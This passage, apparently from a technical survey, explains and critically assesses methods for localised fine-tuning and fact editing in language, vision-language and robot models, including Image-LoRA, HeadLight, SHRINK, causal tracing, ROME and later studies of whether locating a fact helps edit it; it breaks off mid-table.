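A small step along the gradient lowers the loss roughly in proportion to this score. The method therefore selects heads where changing the image content would reduce the error, whether or not those heads attend strongly to the image. It sets the number of heads to select in each layer according to the layer's total score, and within each layer it favours heads with different gradient patterns. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method treats each group of seven query heads that share keys and values as one head,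 and selects 28 of the 112 groups.

### Accuracy and computation

Luo and colleagues tested the method mainly on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model has to point to an item in a screenshot, and RefCOCO, where the target is an object in a photo. They varied the number of image tokens by resizing the images and kept the text at about 850 tokens. Ordinary LoRA trained the query and value matrices in all heads and applied to all tokens. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and how many billion training operations the LoRA additions require per example.

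| Test set | Text to image tokens | Original | LoRA | Image-LoRA | LoRA operations | Image-LoRA operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1 : 5 | 22.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 76.5 | 15.9 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1 : 4 | 15.0 | 30.1 | 31.0 | 64.0 | 12.7 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1 : 3 | 9.0 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 51.4 | 10.0 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1 : 2 | 9.1 | 20.5 | 18.2 | 38.4 | 6.6 |
| RefCOCO | 1 : 1 | 90.8 | 93.4 | 93.6 | 25.9 | 3.4 |
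| RefCOCO | 1 : ½ | 83.0 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 19.4 | 1.6 |

The two methods are about equal when image tokens far outnumber text tokens, differing by one question out of 581 at a text-to-image ratio of 1 : 5. Image-LoRA falls behind on ScreenSpot-Pro when there are fewer image tokens, by 2.2 points at 1 : 2 and by 4.0 points in the 72-billion-parameter version of the model.

Image-LoRA saves proportionally more computation when image tokens make up less of the input, because ordinary LoRA processes every token while Image-LoRA skips the text. As image tokens fall from 83 per cent of the input (a text-to-image ratio of 1 : 5) to 33 per cent (1 : ½), the saving rises from 79 to 92 per cent.

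Most of the reduction, however, comes from leaving out the query matrices. At a ratio of 1:5, ordinary LoRA on the values alone would need 27.8 billion operations, so choosing heads and tokens accounts for only a fifth of the reduction. These figures also exclude the frozen model. Running 5,000 tokens forwards and backwards through a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 140 trillion operations, by the rule of thumb of four operations per frozen parameter for each token. Image-LoRA saves 61 billion operations, which is less than 0.05 per cent of that. It could easily be slower in practice, since Luo and colleagues say it needs specially optimised code to run at a competitive speed.

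Training only the selected heads reduces the number of trained parameters from 2.5 million to 0.63 million. On other tasks and models, the results are again close to those of ordinary LoRA. This method scores 86.2 per cent against LoRA's 86.3 on questions about text in images and 78.4 against 78.0 on questions about videos, and it is within 0.8 points of LoRA on RefCOCO for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL3-8B.

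### Forgetting

Image-LoRA corrects only image tokens, so it can't change the model's answers to questions without an image. After Image-LoRA training on ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored 25.55 per cent on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Ordinary LoRA lowered the score to 24.79 per cent, or 10 fewer correct answers out of 1,319.

This protection doesn't depend on the choice of heads. Ordinary LoRA would give the same protection if one kept its additions separate from the weights and switched them off for questions without images. Image-LoRA's correction always has to stay separate because it applies to only some positions, and the program has to find the image tokens in every input.

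A more informative test used ViLP, a set of questions each paired with several images. Luo and colleagues trained on images where the answer can be guessed from the question, then tested on images where that guess is wrong. Image-LoRA scored 7.67 points higher than ordinary LoRA, probably because it had less opportunity to learn to guess from the text.

### Does the choice of heads matter?

The next table averages accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro over the four token ratios.

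| Trained part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9 |
| Queries and values, all heads, all tokens | 28.3 |
| Values, all heads, all tokens | 27.3 |
| Values, all heads, image tokens | 27.2 |
| Values, 28 selected heads, image tokens | 27.8 |
| Values, 28 random heads, image tokens | 25.4 |
| Values, one random head per layer, image tokens | 25.0 |
| Values, 28 heads that attend to the right region, image tokens | 23.8 |

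Leaving out the text tokens barely lowers performance, and training 28 selected heads works as well as training all 112. But the selected heads beat random ones by only 2.4 points, and heads whose attention best matched the correct region of the screenshot did worse than random ones. This supports Liu and colleagues' objection to Dyslexify, that where a head attends is a poor predictor of what it contributes.

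Even the advantage of 2.4 points depends on the settings. When Luo and colleagues changed how they divided the places among layers or how much they favoured varied heads, the average fell to between 25.6 and 26.5 per cent, 0.2 to 1.1 points above the average for random heads. They divided the dataset into training and test questions only, so they may have used the test results to choose the best values.

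### Interaction heads and motion heads

HeadLight selects heads for two more specific functions. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* for world-action models, which generate a video of what should happen next together with the robot's movements. Their main model, Zero-WAM, has 10 billion parameters and learns a new task from a video of a person doing it. It has 720 attention heads for video and a matching set for actions. Each action head reads the keys and values of the video head in the same position.

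A next-interaction head responds to the place where the robot will next grasp or release something. To find these heads, Zhu and colleagues hide the token that covers this place and measure the relative change in each head's output:

D = ‖O − O′‖² / ‖O‖²

where O is the normal output and O′ is the output with the token hidden. They repeat this with four control tokens: a random one, one equally far from the gripper, the previous target and the target after next. The head's score is the smallest of the four values of log(D for the target / D for the control). Suppose hiding the target gives 0.08 and hiding the controls gives 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04. The score is log 2, or about 0.69. A head that responds equally to the next target and the one after it scores at most zero, however strongly it responds.

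For motion heads, the method compares attention with movement. If a patch of the current frame attends to a patch two places to its left in the previous frame, the head's attention implies movement two places to the right. The method averages these displacements, weighted by attention, and compares their direction with optical flow, a standard estimate of how each part of the image moved. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two.

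Zhu and colleagues keep the top 24 interaction heads and the top 48 motion heads. In Zero-WAM, the two sets don't overlap. The search for these heads needs only a few demonstrations per task and no training, but it does need marked interaction targets, which the simulator supplied in these experiments.

Both scores measure what a head responds to. To test whether the heads cause success, Zhu and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero in a fully fine-tuned Zero-WAM and ran the model on new tasks.

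| Heads removed | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9 |
| 24 random heads | 53.9 |
| 24 interaction heads | 40.6 |
| 48 random heads | 47.4 |
| 48 motion heads | 0.9 |

Without the interaction heads, the robot often missed the object, and without the motion heads, the predicted video became incoherent. The effect of removing the motion heads on success depended on whether the model generates future frames when it runs. In Fast-WAM, which doesn't generate them, removing the motion heads lowered success to 90.5 per cent, compared with 91.8 per cent when random heads were removed. In Cosmos3-Edge, which generates them, success was 37.5 per cent without the motion heads and 96.6 per cent when random heads were removed.

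### Two training signals

HeadLight trains the 24 interaction heads using only the error in the predicted video. When the model aims at the wrong object, the mistake usually appears in the video first, so improving the video should correct the aim.

Motion errors, by contrast, tend to occur because the robot's movements don't follow the video, although the video itself is plausible. HeadLight therefore leaves the motion heads frozen and trains the 48 action heads that read from them, using only the error in the predicted actions. The method doesn't change the heads whose removal does the most damage.

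HeadLight changes the full query, key, value and output matrices of each of the 72 trained heads. These matrices hold about 1.57 million weights per head and 113.3 million in total, or 1.1 per cent of the model. Users can merge the changes into the original weights afterwards, as with LoRA.

### Success on new tasks

Zhu and colleagues trained on 43 simulated two-armed tasks and tested on six others, with 300 attempts at each. They excluded a seventh test task, opening a microwave, because in about 90 per cent of the successes the robot had only knocked the door open. Full fine-tuning and LoRA were trained on the same data with the combined error. The LoRA additions covered all the attention heads and had 113.5 million parameters in Zero-WAM, almost exactly as many as HeadLight.

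They repeated the comparison on a real robot arm with four practised tasks and four new ones, and on LingBot-VA, which follows written instructions. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Method | Zero-WAM: new, simulated | Practised, real | New, real | LingBot-VA: new, simulated | Practised, real | New, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.0 | – | – | 15.5 | – | – |
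| Full fine-tuning | 57.9 | 80.0 | 48.8 | 32.6 | 73.8 | 50.0 |
| LoRA | 58.7 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 34.1 | 71.3 | 61.3 |
| HeadLight | 62.3 | 87.5 | 68.8 | 38.2 | 83.8 | 72.5 |

HeadLight has the highest success rate in every column. On the real robot, its advantage over full fine-tuning on new tasks is large. Its advantage over LoRA is less certain, because each figure comes from only 80 attempts. Across both models, HeadLight succeeded in 113 of 160 attempts and LoRA in 97 of 160. This difference gives a z of about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

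### Location, parameter count or training signal

HeadLight differs from full fine-tuning in where it changes the model, how many parameters it trains and what training signal it uses. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate some of these differences on Zero-WAM by training with only parts of the method and by training random heads.

| Trained part | Parameters | Success on new simulated tasks (%) |
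|---|---|---|
| 24 interaction heads | 37.8 million | 56.2 |
| 24 random heads | 37.8 million | 52.2 |
| 48 action heads paired with motion heads | 75.5 million | 56.1 |
| 48 random heads | 75.5 million | 54.3 |
| Both groups (HeadLight) | 113.3 million | 62.3 |
| Both groups, random heads | 113.3 million | 57.3 |
| LoRA | 113.5 million | 58.7 |
| Whole model | 10.0 billion | 57.9 |

Training fewer parameters makes little difference by itself. LoRA, training randomly chosen heads, and full fine-tuning score within 1.4 points of one another, although full fine-tuning changes almost 90 times as many parameters.

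Separate training signals don't seem to be enough either. The random heads probably received them too, yet did no better than LoRA trained on the combined error. The remaining explanation is the choice of heads, which is worth 5 points when the number of parameters is equal. Separate signals could still help the selected heads in particular, but showing that would require training the same 72 heads on the combined error, which the published comparisons don't include.

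Five points is not much more than the apparent noise. Training the top 12, 24, 36 and 48 interaction heads gave success rates of 50.1, 56.2, 52.8 and 55.1 per cent. The dip at 36 has no obvious cause, so results may vary by a few points between training runs. Zhu and colleagues also chose 24 partly because it did best on these six test tasks. The real-robot results are better evidence in this respect, because the researchers kept the heads they had already selected in simulation. The random controls use the same number of heads, but the selected heads are mostly in the middle layers, so random heads from those layers would be a stricter control.

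### Memory and training time

Zhu and colleagues say that HeadLight needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, but they give no measurements. At 12 bytes per trained parameter, gradients and optimiser averages would take about 120 gigabytes for the whole model and 1.4 gigabytes for HeadLight. LoRA would also take 1.4 gigabytes, so selecting heads would use no less memory than LoRA.

Other robot models show similar kinds of savings. *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that combining LoRA with full training of the vision encoder cut the memory for weights and optimiser from 36.2 to 10.8 gibibytes on the robot model π₀, with no detectable loss of performance on four assembly tasks. Using LoRA for the vision encoder too, or freezing the vision-language part of the model, made performance significantly worse. Adapting a model to a new robot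 may therefore require changes to how the model processes images that editing a few heads would not provide.

*Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* gives training times for a forerunner of HeadLight, which selects 20 heads separately for each task. The forerunner took 189 minutes to train π₀, compared with 239 for LoRA, and trained 79 million parameters instead of 1.8 billion. Training 96 per cent fewer parameters reduced the time by only 21 per cent.

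The earlier method also trains the MLP blocks that follow the selected heads, and this proved essential. When π₀.₅, a newer version of the model, had to put a marker in a mug, training only the heads' queries gave 10 per cent success, the same as no training. Adding the MLP blocks raised it to 80 per cent. In the main experiment on this task, the method succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time and LoRA 62.5 per cent. Distracting objects lowered both rates by 32.5 percentage points, so the method was no more resistant to them than LoRA.

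### Changing attention without training

An edit made while the model runs can also target the heads that read an image. Many heads give a large share of their attention to one token near the start of the input, called an attention sink, whatever the input is. In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) copied the sink's key to a second token in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the original sink blocked. Attention to the second token rose from 0.1 to 76 per cent. Copying the sink's value had no such effect, so the key causes the high attention.

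The keys of ordinary tokens also point partly along or against the sink's key. The method, SHRINK, reduces that part. If u is the sink's key scaled to length one, each key k becomes

k′ = k − β(k · u)u

where β is between 0.2 and 0.7. This changes how image and question tokens compete with each other for attention. For example, suppose the query's product with u, including the usual scaling, is 2, and two tokens have components of 1.0 and 0.2 along u. With β = 0.5, their scores fall by 1.0 and 0.2. The first token's attention relative to the second is multiplied by e^−0.8, or 0.45, so a token that received twice as much attention now receives slightly less.

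At every generated token, SHRINK checks each head in the eligible layers. A head qualifies if it gives at least 20 per cent of its attention to the image, or at least 20 per cent to the question and answer options. On sample questions, 8 to 19 per cent of heads qualified at each step, depending on the model. The method recalculates attention in the qualifying heads with the changed keys and does not change the values.

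The models had to reason before choosing an answer. With sampling, a model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, while with greedy decoding it always picks the most likely word. The table shows the change in average accuracy over nine benchmarks with sampling, in percentage points, followed by accuracy on five of those benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Nine benchmarks, sampled | Five, sampled: before | After | Five, greedy: before | After |
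|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +5.1 | 53.2 | 57.1 | 62.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +2.7 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.8 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.0 | 78.2 | 78.3 | 78.8 | 77.7 |

Only the two models with the lowest scores improved substantially, and both improved more from switching from sampling to greedy decoding than from the edit. The edit may also have helped partly by making answers clearer or more complete, because unfinished or ambiguous answers counted as wrong. The largest gain was on VSR, a set of true-or-false questions about spatial relations, where LLaVA-OneVision rose from 42.6 to 53.4 per cent. The first score is below chance, so the unedited model probably often failed to give a valid answer.

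SHRINK needs no training and no extra run of the model, but choosing β requires labelled questions. The method also adds work at every generated token, roughly 1 to 2 per cent more arithmetic for a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1,600-token input. The slowdown could be greater, because fast attention code normally doesn't store the attention weights that the method has to check.

In a separate run with a fixed β for each model, random directions changed the nine-benchmark average by less than 1 point in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, while the sink direction raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points respectively. These controls all used the same rule for choosing heads, so they support the choice of edit direction but do not test the 20 per cent threshold.

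## Changing a single fact, and whether its location matters

In the comparisons so far, training randomly chosen heads usually gave most of the improvement from training selected ones. Backing down under pressure or handling an object may involve too many parts of a model for the exact choice to matter much. A single fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, is more likely to be stored in one place. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find that place and ROME (rank-one model editing) to rewrite the fact there. ROME worked well, but later experiments found that tracing a fact hardly helps predict which layer to edit.

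### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. It runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes with "Seattle". There are three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model works normally, and the researcher saves the residual stream at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
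3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the saved vector at one layer and one token. The later layers compute from there as usual.

The effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the third step for every layer and token shows where information about the fact passes through the model.

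Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts and found two important places. One was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that middle MLP blocks recall facts about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

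### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME changes only W, the matrix that turns the activations of an MLP block's neurons into the block's output, and only in one layer. It treats W as a store of pairs. The neuron activations for a subject are the key k, and the vector Wk that the block adds to the stream is the value. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME replaces W with

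W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Each term has its own job:

- **k** identifies the subject. It is the average of the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" after 50 short random openings, so that the edit does not depend on the preceding words.
- **v** is the output that would make the model answer "Paris". ROME finds it by gradient descent with all the weights frozen. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that it remains a tower.
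- **v − Wk** is the difference between the output ROME wants and the current one.
- **C** records which directions other keys commonly use, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ concentrates the change in directions that other keys seldom use.
- **kᵀC⁻¹k** is a single number that scales the change so that W′k equals v exactly.

The change is called rank-one because it is the product of one column and one row. For example, suppose the Space Needle's key k is (1, 1), and the block's output has to change from (1, 0) for Seattle to (0, 1) for Paris. If other subjects use the first direction often and the second rarely, C might have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), the scaling number is 1.25, and Λ = (−0.8, 0.8). The output for the Space Needle changes by (−1, 1), as intended. A subject with the key (1, 0) gets a change of (−0.2, 0.2), which is a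 fifth of the Space Needle's change, instead of the half it would get without C.

### Measuring an edit

An edit should change the model's answer, hold when someone rephrases the question, and leave other facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to measure all three, with 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. By the first measure, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The second repeats this test with rephrased prompts. The third uses similar subjects that share the original answer, such as other landmarks in Seattle, and counts how often the model still gives that answer the higher probability.

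| Method (%) | GPT-2 XL: edit | Rephrased | Other subjects | GPT-J: edit | Rephrased | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

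Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed to carry it over to new wordings, while ROME largely avoided both problems. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from the edited models. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from limited fine-tuning, though they found ROME's somewhat less fluent. But both fine-tuning baselines changed only one layer, so the table compares ways of changing a chosen layer and doesn't show whether choosing a layer is better than training the whole model.

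The evidence for the location itself came from running ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and edits there generalised best around the 18th layer, within the range identified by tracing. But the tracing effects and editing results being compared are both averages, so their agreement doesn't show that tracing a particular fact reveals where to edit it.

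### Tracing and editing the same fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, completes correctly. Many had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing this model. The effects peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others.

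For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and used ROME to edit the fact at each of them. They restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time and took the largest effect over all tokens, expressed as a share of the probability that the noise had removed. In their Space Needle example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.47, the effect would be 0.469/0.922, or 51 per cent. They scored each edit in a similar way:

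rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability all the way to 1.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effects and rewrite scores was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. It should be positive if a fact is easiest to change where it is stored. Hase and colleagues also ran a regression, in which the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent.

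Part of this result is a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7 per cent probably reflects mostly the failure of edits at the last layer, and there was little other variation for tracing to explain. Edits at the last layer fail because no later attention layer can carry the change from the subject to the end of the prompt. But the ceiling effect can't explain the whole result, because Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored rephrased prompts and similar subjects, and when they used a different dataset, GPT-2 XL, or a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

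"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also considers whether tracing was being compared with the wrong kind of edit, since tracing restores a true answer from a noisy input, while ROME inserts a false answer given a clean one. The paper therefore tests five tasks, illustrated here with the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Task | Subject in the prompt | Goal of the edit |
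|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Clean | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Produce the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely |

The experiments used ROME, MEMIT (a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers), and limited fine-tuning of one layer or five on each task. Once the choice of layer was accounted for, the tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2 per cent of the variation in editing success. The relation was strongest when fine-tuning was used for fact forcing, the task most like tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. Tracing was no more useful for erasing a fact than for inserting a new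 one, although erasing seems the task most likely to depend on where the fact is stored.

### Why a fact can be changed where it is not stored

A later layer can cancel what an earlier one added to the residual stream, and an edit can come before the layers that normally supply the fact. ROME accounts for the later layers because it finds v by running the rest of the model with v in place and adjusting v until the answer is "Paris". If layers 16 to 20 still add 3 to the score for "Seattle", the optimisation can make v raise the score for "Paris" by more than 3. It can also change the stream so that the later layers no longer detect the subject and stop supplying "Seattle".

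Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, based on evidence that exchanging layers changes a transformer's behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues cite contrary evidence that exchanging layers does serious damage, so they find their own explanation surprising. However, an edit can work without interchangeable layers as long as each layer can produce an output that later layers will turn into the new answer, and ROME searches for such an output.

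The two studies are therefore compatible. Researchers use tracing to find where the information is during a normal run, and editing to find where a change can alter the answer. On average, tracing identifies MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, which are suitable places for a ROME edit. But researchers can't use it to choose a layer for each fact, such as layer 5 for one and layer 18 for another.

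### The case for a different kind of localisation

The best defence of localisation comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024). In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, they also found that edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than training the whole model. They explain that these methods judge a component by its effect on the output, which tends to pick out components that extract a fact and put it into words. Changing those components may leave the fact available to other parts of the model. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLP layers that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject, which they call the fact lookup mechanism.

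They found these layers in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B in two ways. They trained probes to predict the sports of 1,567 athletes and chose the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. The CounterFact answers are too varied for such a probe, so they used path patching twice, first to find the components that affect the answer directly, then to find the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

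Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the chosen lookup layers to make the model give false answers, and also trained on other facts and ordinary text to limit damage. They compared this with fine-tuning components chosen by tracing, random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model. The lookup layers, the traced components and the random selections had equal numbers of parameters.

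Two of their tests go beyond rephrasing. The first uses multiple-choice questions, which an edit may fail if it changes only how the model completes a sentence. The second retrains the edited model on the true answers for half of the edited facts and checks whether the model also recovers the other half. If it does, the original information was probably still in the model. For edits to facts about individual athletes, changing the lookup layers was most robust in both tests, and probes of the model's activations also found more of the new answer and less of the old one.

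This is evidence that location affects how thorough an edit is, an effect Hase and colleagues could easily have missed with their measures of success. It doesn't support the earlier claim that one should trace each fact and edit it where the trace is strongest, because Guo and colleagues chose their layers for whole groups of facts.

### Fine-tuning without the faulty baseline

Studies of fact editing have usually reported that ordinary fine-tuning of one layer works poorly, although it should work if nearly any layer can hold a new fact. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attributed the poor results to training the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moving on to the next and never returning. Later facts overwrote earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues edited 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B this way, in five groups, the success rate at the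 end was 96 per cent for the last group and 51 per cent for the first.

Ordinary training goes through the whole training set repeatedly. Adopting only this practice raised the success rate of a common fine-tuning baseline from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent, and that of AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA, from 3.8 to 90.5 per cent. General ability still suffered, but averaging the gradient over several facts at each step, which is also usual in ordinary training, removed much of the damage.

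Yang and colleagues then tested where to train. In each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, they separately fine-tuned five parts: the whole layer, the attention block, the MLP block, and each of two matrices in the MLP block. They used the same 1,000 facts for all 160 locations. The edits succeeded almost perfectly at nearly every location, with occasional drops for the larger parts. Results were the same for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Testing nearly every location is a much stronger check than using a few random ones as a control, and the results support the idea that many layers could store a fact.

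The location did affect the other two measures. Edits held up best under rephrasing when they were in early layers (roughly 3 to 8), with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Editing larger parts also held up better under rephrasing than editing a single matrix. The model kept the most general ability when the edit was confined to a single matrix, especially in the later layers. Yang and colleagues prioritized general ability and chose the MLP block's output matrix in layer 22 for Llama, the same kind of matrix that ROME changes.

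The next table compares the result with specialised editing methods after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit is a variant of MEMIT designed to protect other stored facts, and RLEdit trains a separate network to predict the weight changes. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

| Method (%) | Edit succeeds | Holds under rephrasing | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 57.3 |
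| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 |
| Fine-tuning one matrix | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

These tests are harder than Meng and colleagues' because the model has to generate the new answer, not just give it a higher probability than the old one. Fine-tuning also has an advantage because it trains on each fact many times. Someone who wants to add a new fact later has to keep the old ones and train on them again. Fine-tuning also does not always generalise well. On CounterFact, whose rephrased prompts begin with irrelevant text, 99.7 per cent of edits to Qwen2.5-7B succeeded but only 11.8 per cent held under rephrasing, compared with 40.9 per cent for MEMIT. Still, the method scaled to 100,000 facts in a 72-billion-parameter model with 99.8 per cent success, while the model's general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5 per cent.

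Yang and colleagues also tried training several layers at once and training the whole model, but left both out of the comparison because they performed poorly and disrupted the model's general ability. So restricting an edit can matter a great deal even when its exact location hardly affects success. However, Yang and colleagues give no figures for whole-model training, and it isn't always so destructive. Guo and colleagues kept it as a serious baseline, but they edited much smaller sets of facts (16 or 64) and included other facts and ordinary text in the training. Yang and colleagues trained on a single question and answer for each fact. Better training data may therefore provide part of the benefit of restricting the edit.

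### A model trained only on invented facts

The side effects of an edit are hard to measure in a normal language model because nobody has a complete list of the facts it has stored. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) avoided this problem in *Behemoth* by training a small model, with 31 million parameters and six layers, entirely on invented facts. These covered 120,000 subjects with six attributes each, and every attribute had 400 possible values. The trained model recalled about 95 per cent of the facts, so the researchers could check how an edit affected the rest.

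They fine-tuned every combination of the six layers, using the attention blocks, the MLP blocks or both. Training one block in one layer was enough to change one fact, or ten, while keeping the others accurate. When they changed one fact, training any additional layer tended to lower accuracy on the remaining facts. When they changed ten, training more layers generally helped, especially the last one. But the best results came from training only part of the model, such as the MLP blocks in the first and last layers.

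Iofinova and Alistarh then ran causal tracing, substituting a different subject instead of adding random noise. At the subject's position, the first layer mattered most. ROME also worked best at that layer, but fine-tuning preserved the other facts better when applied to the last layers. The best location therefore depends on the editing method as well as the fact, and tracing only the original behaviour can't account for the method.

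The researchers also used the invented facts to check whether an edit changed connected facts. In one version of the data, two attributes always had the same value. ROME changed the first attribute every time, but the second changed only about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained the model to forget the first attribute for all subjects, full fine-tuning left the second almost intact. With LoRA, the model either mostly forgot the second attribute or almost entirely kept it, depending on which layers they trained. These results support Guo and colleagues' argument that two edits with the same immediate result can differ in how much of the old information they remove.

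No method correctly updated facts across a longer chain. If a person works at a company in Springfield and an edit changes their employer, the person's town should change to the new employer's. In the equivalent test, the dependent fact almost never changed. The model could hold only about two thirds as many subjects when the data had this structure, so it had probably stored the two facts separately.

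### Facts about images

In vision-language models, the component one edits can matter more than the layer. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, corrected BLIP-2's wrong answers about images using MEND, which trains a network to turn the gradient for one example into a weight change. Edits to the language model succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, but edits to the vision module succeeded only 65.2 per cent.

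Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared three ways of choosing which of the language model's layers to edit. The first always edits the last three layers, the second edits the layers with the largest average effect in causal tracing, and the third chooses layers separately for each example. The third applies the logit lens before and after each MLP block in the second half of the model and picks the blocks that most increase the probability of the desired answer. A network similar to MEND then produces the weight changes. The last column of the table shows the share of unrelated questions about the same image whose answers stayed the same.

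| Layers edited (%) | Edit succeeds | Holds under rephrasing | Unrelated text questions unchanged | Related questions about the image correct | Unrelated questions about the image unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.8 | 93.1 | 96.4 | 70.9 | 19.8 |
| Chosen by tracing | 95.2 | 93.3 | 96.8 | 75.0 | 17.4 |
| Chosen for each example | 96.0 | 91.1 | 95.9 | 76.3 | 19.7 |

Most scores differ by less than 3 points. The exception is related questions, where choosing layers for each example scored 5.4 points higher than editing the last three layers, but only 1.2 higher than using tracing. Gu and colleagues did not include a control with random layers. Whichever layers they edited, the model changed its answer to about four fifths of the unrelated questions about the same image, so the choice of layers did not solve the largest problem. They label these results as coming from Gemma3,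 but the label may be wrong, because the first row is identical to the one they report elsewhere for MEND on another model, InternVL3.5, and very different from their result for MEND on Gemma3.

An edit may also work only for the kind of input used to make it. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026), Fu, Wang and colleagues found corrections that held when the model received an image with a question but failed when the same question came as text alone. To explain this, they measured how much each neuron directly raised the answer's score. In InstructBLIP, the 50 neurons with the largest effect for text questions had almost no overlap with the 50 for questions that referred to the subject only through an image (0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1). Their method, DECODE, therefore edits the two sets in separate stages, using text questions for one and image questions for the other.

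The table shows the percentage of successful edits. SERAC leaves the model unchanged and stores corrections in a separate memory, while FiNE edits selected neurons without separating the two sets.

| Method | InstructBLIP: text alone | Image and text | LLaVA: text alone | Image and text | Qwen-VL: text alone | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.2 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
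| SERAC | 28.1 | 99.6 | 26.6 | 99.6 | 27.8 | 99.8 |
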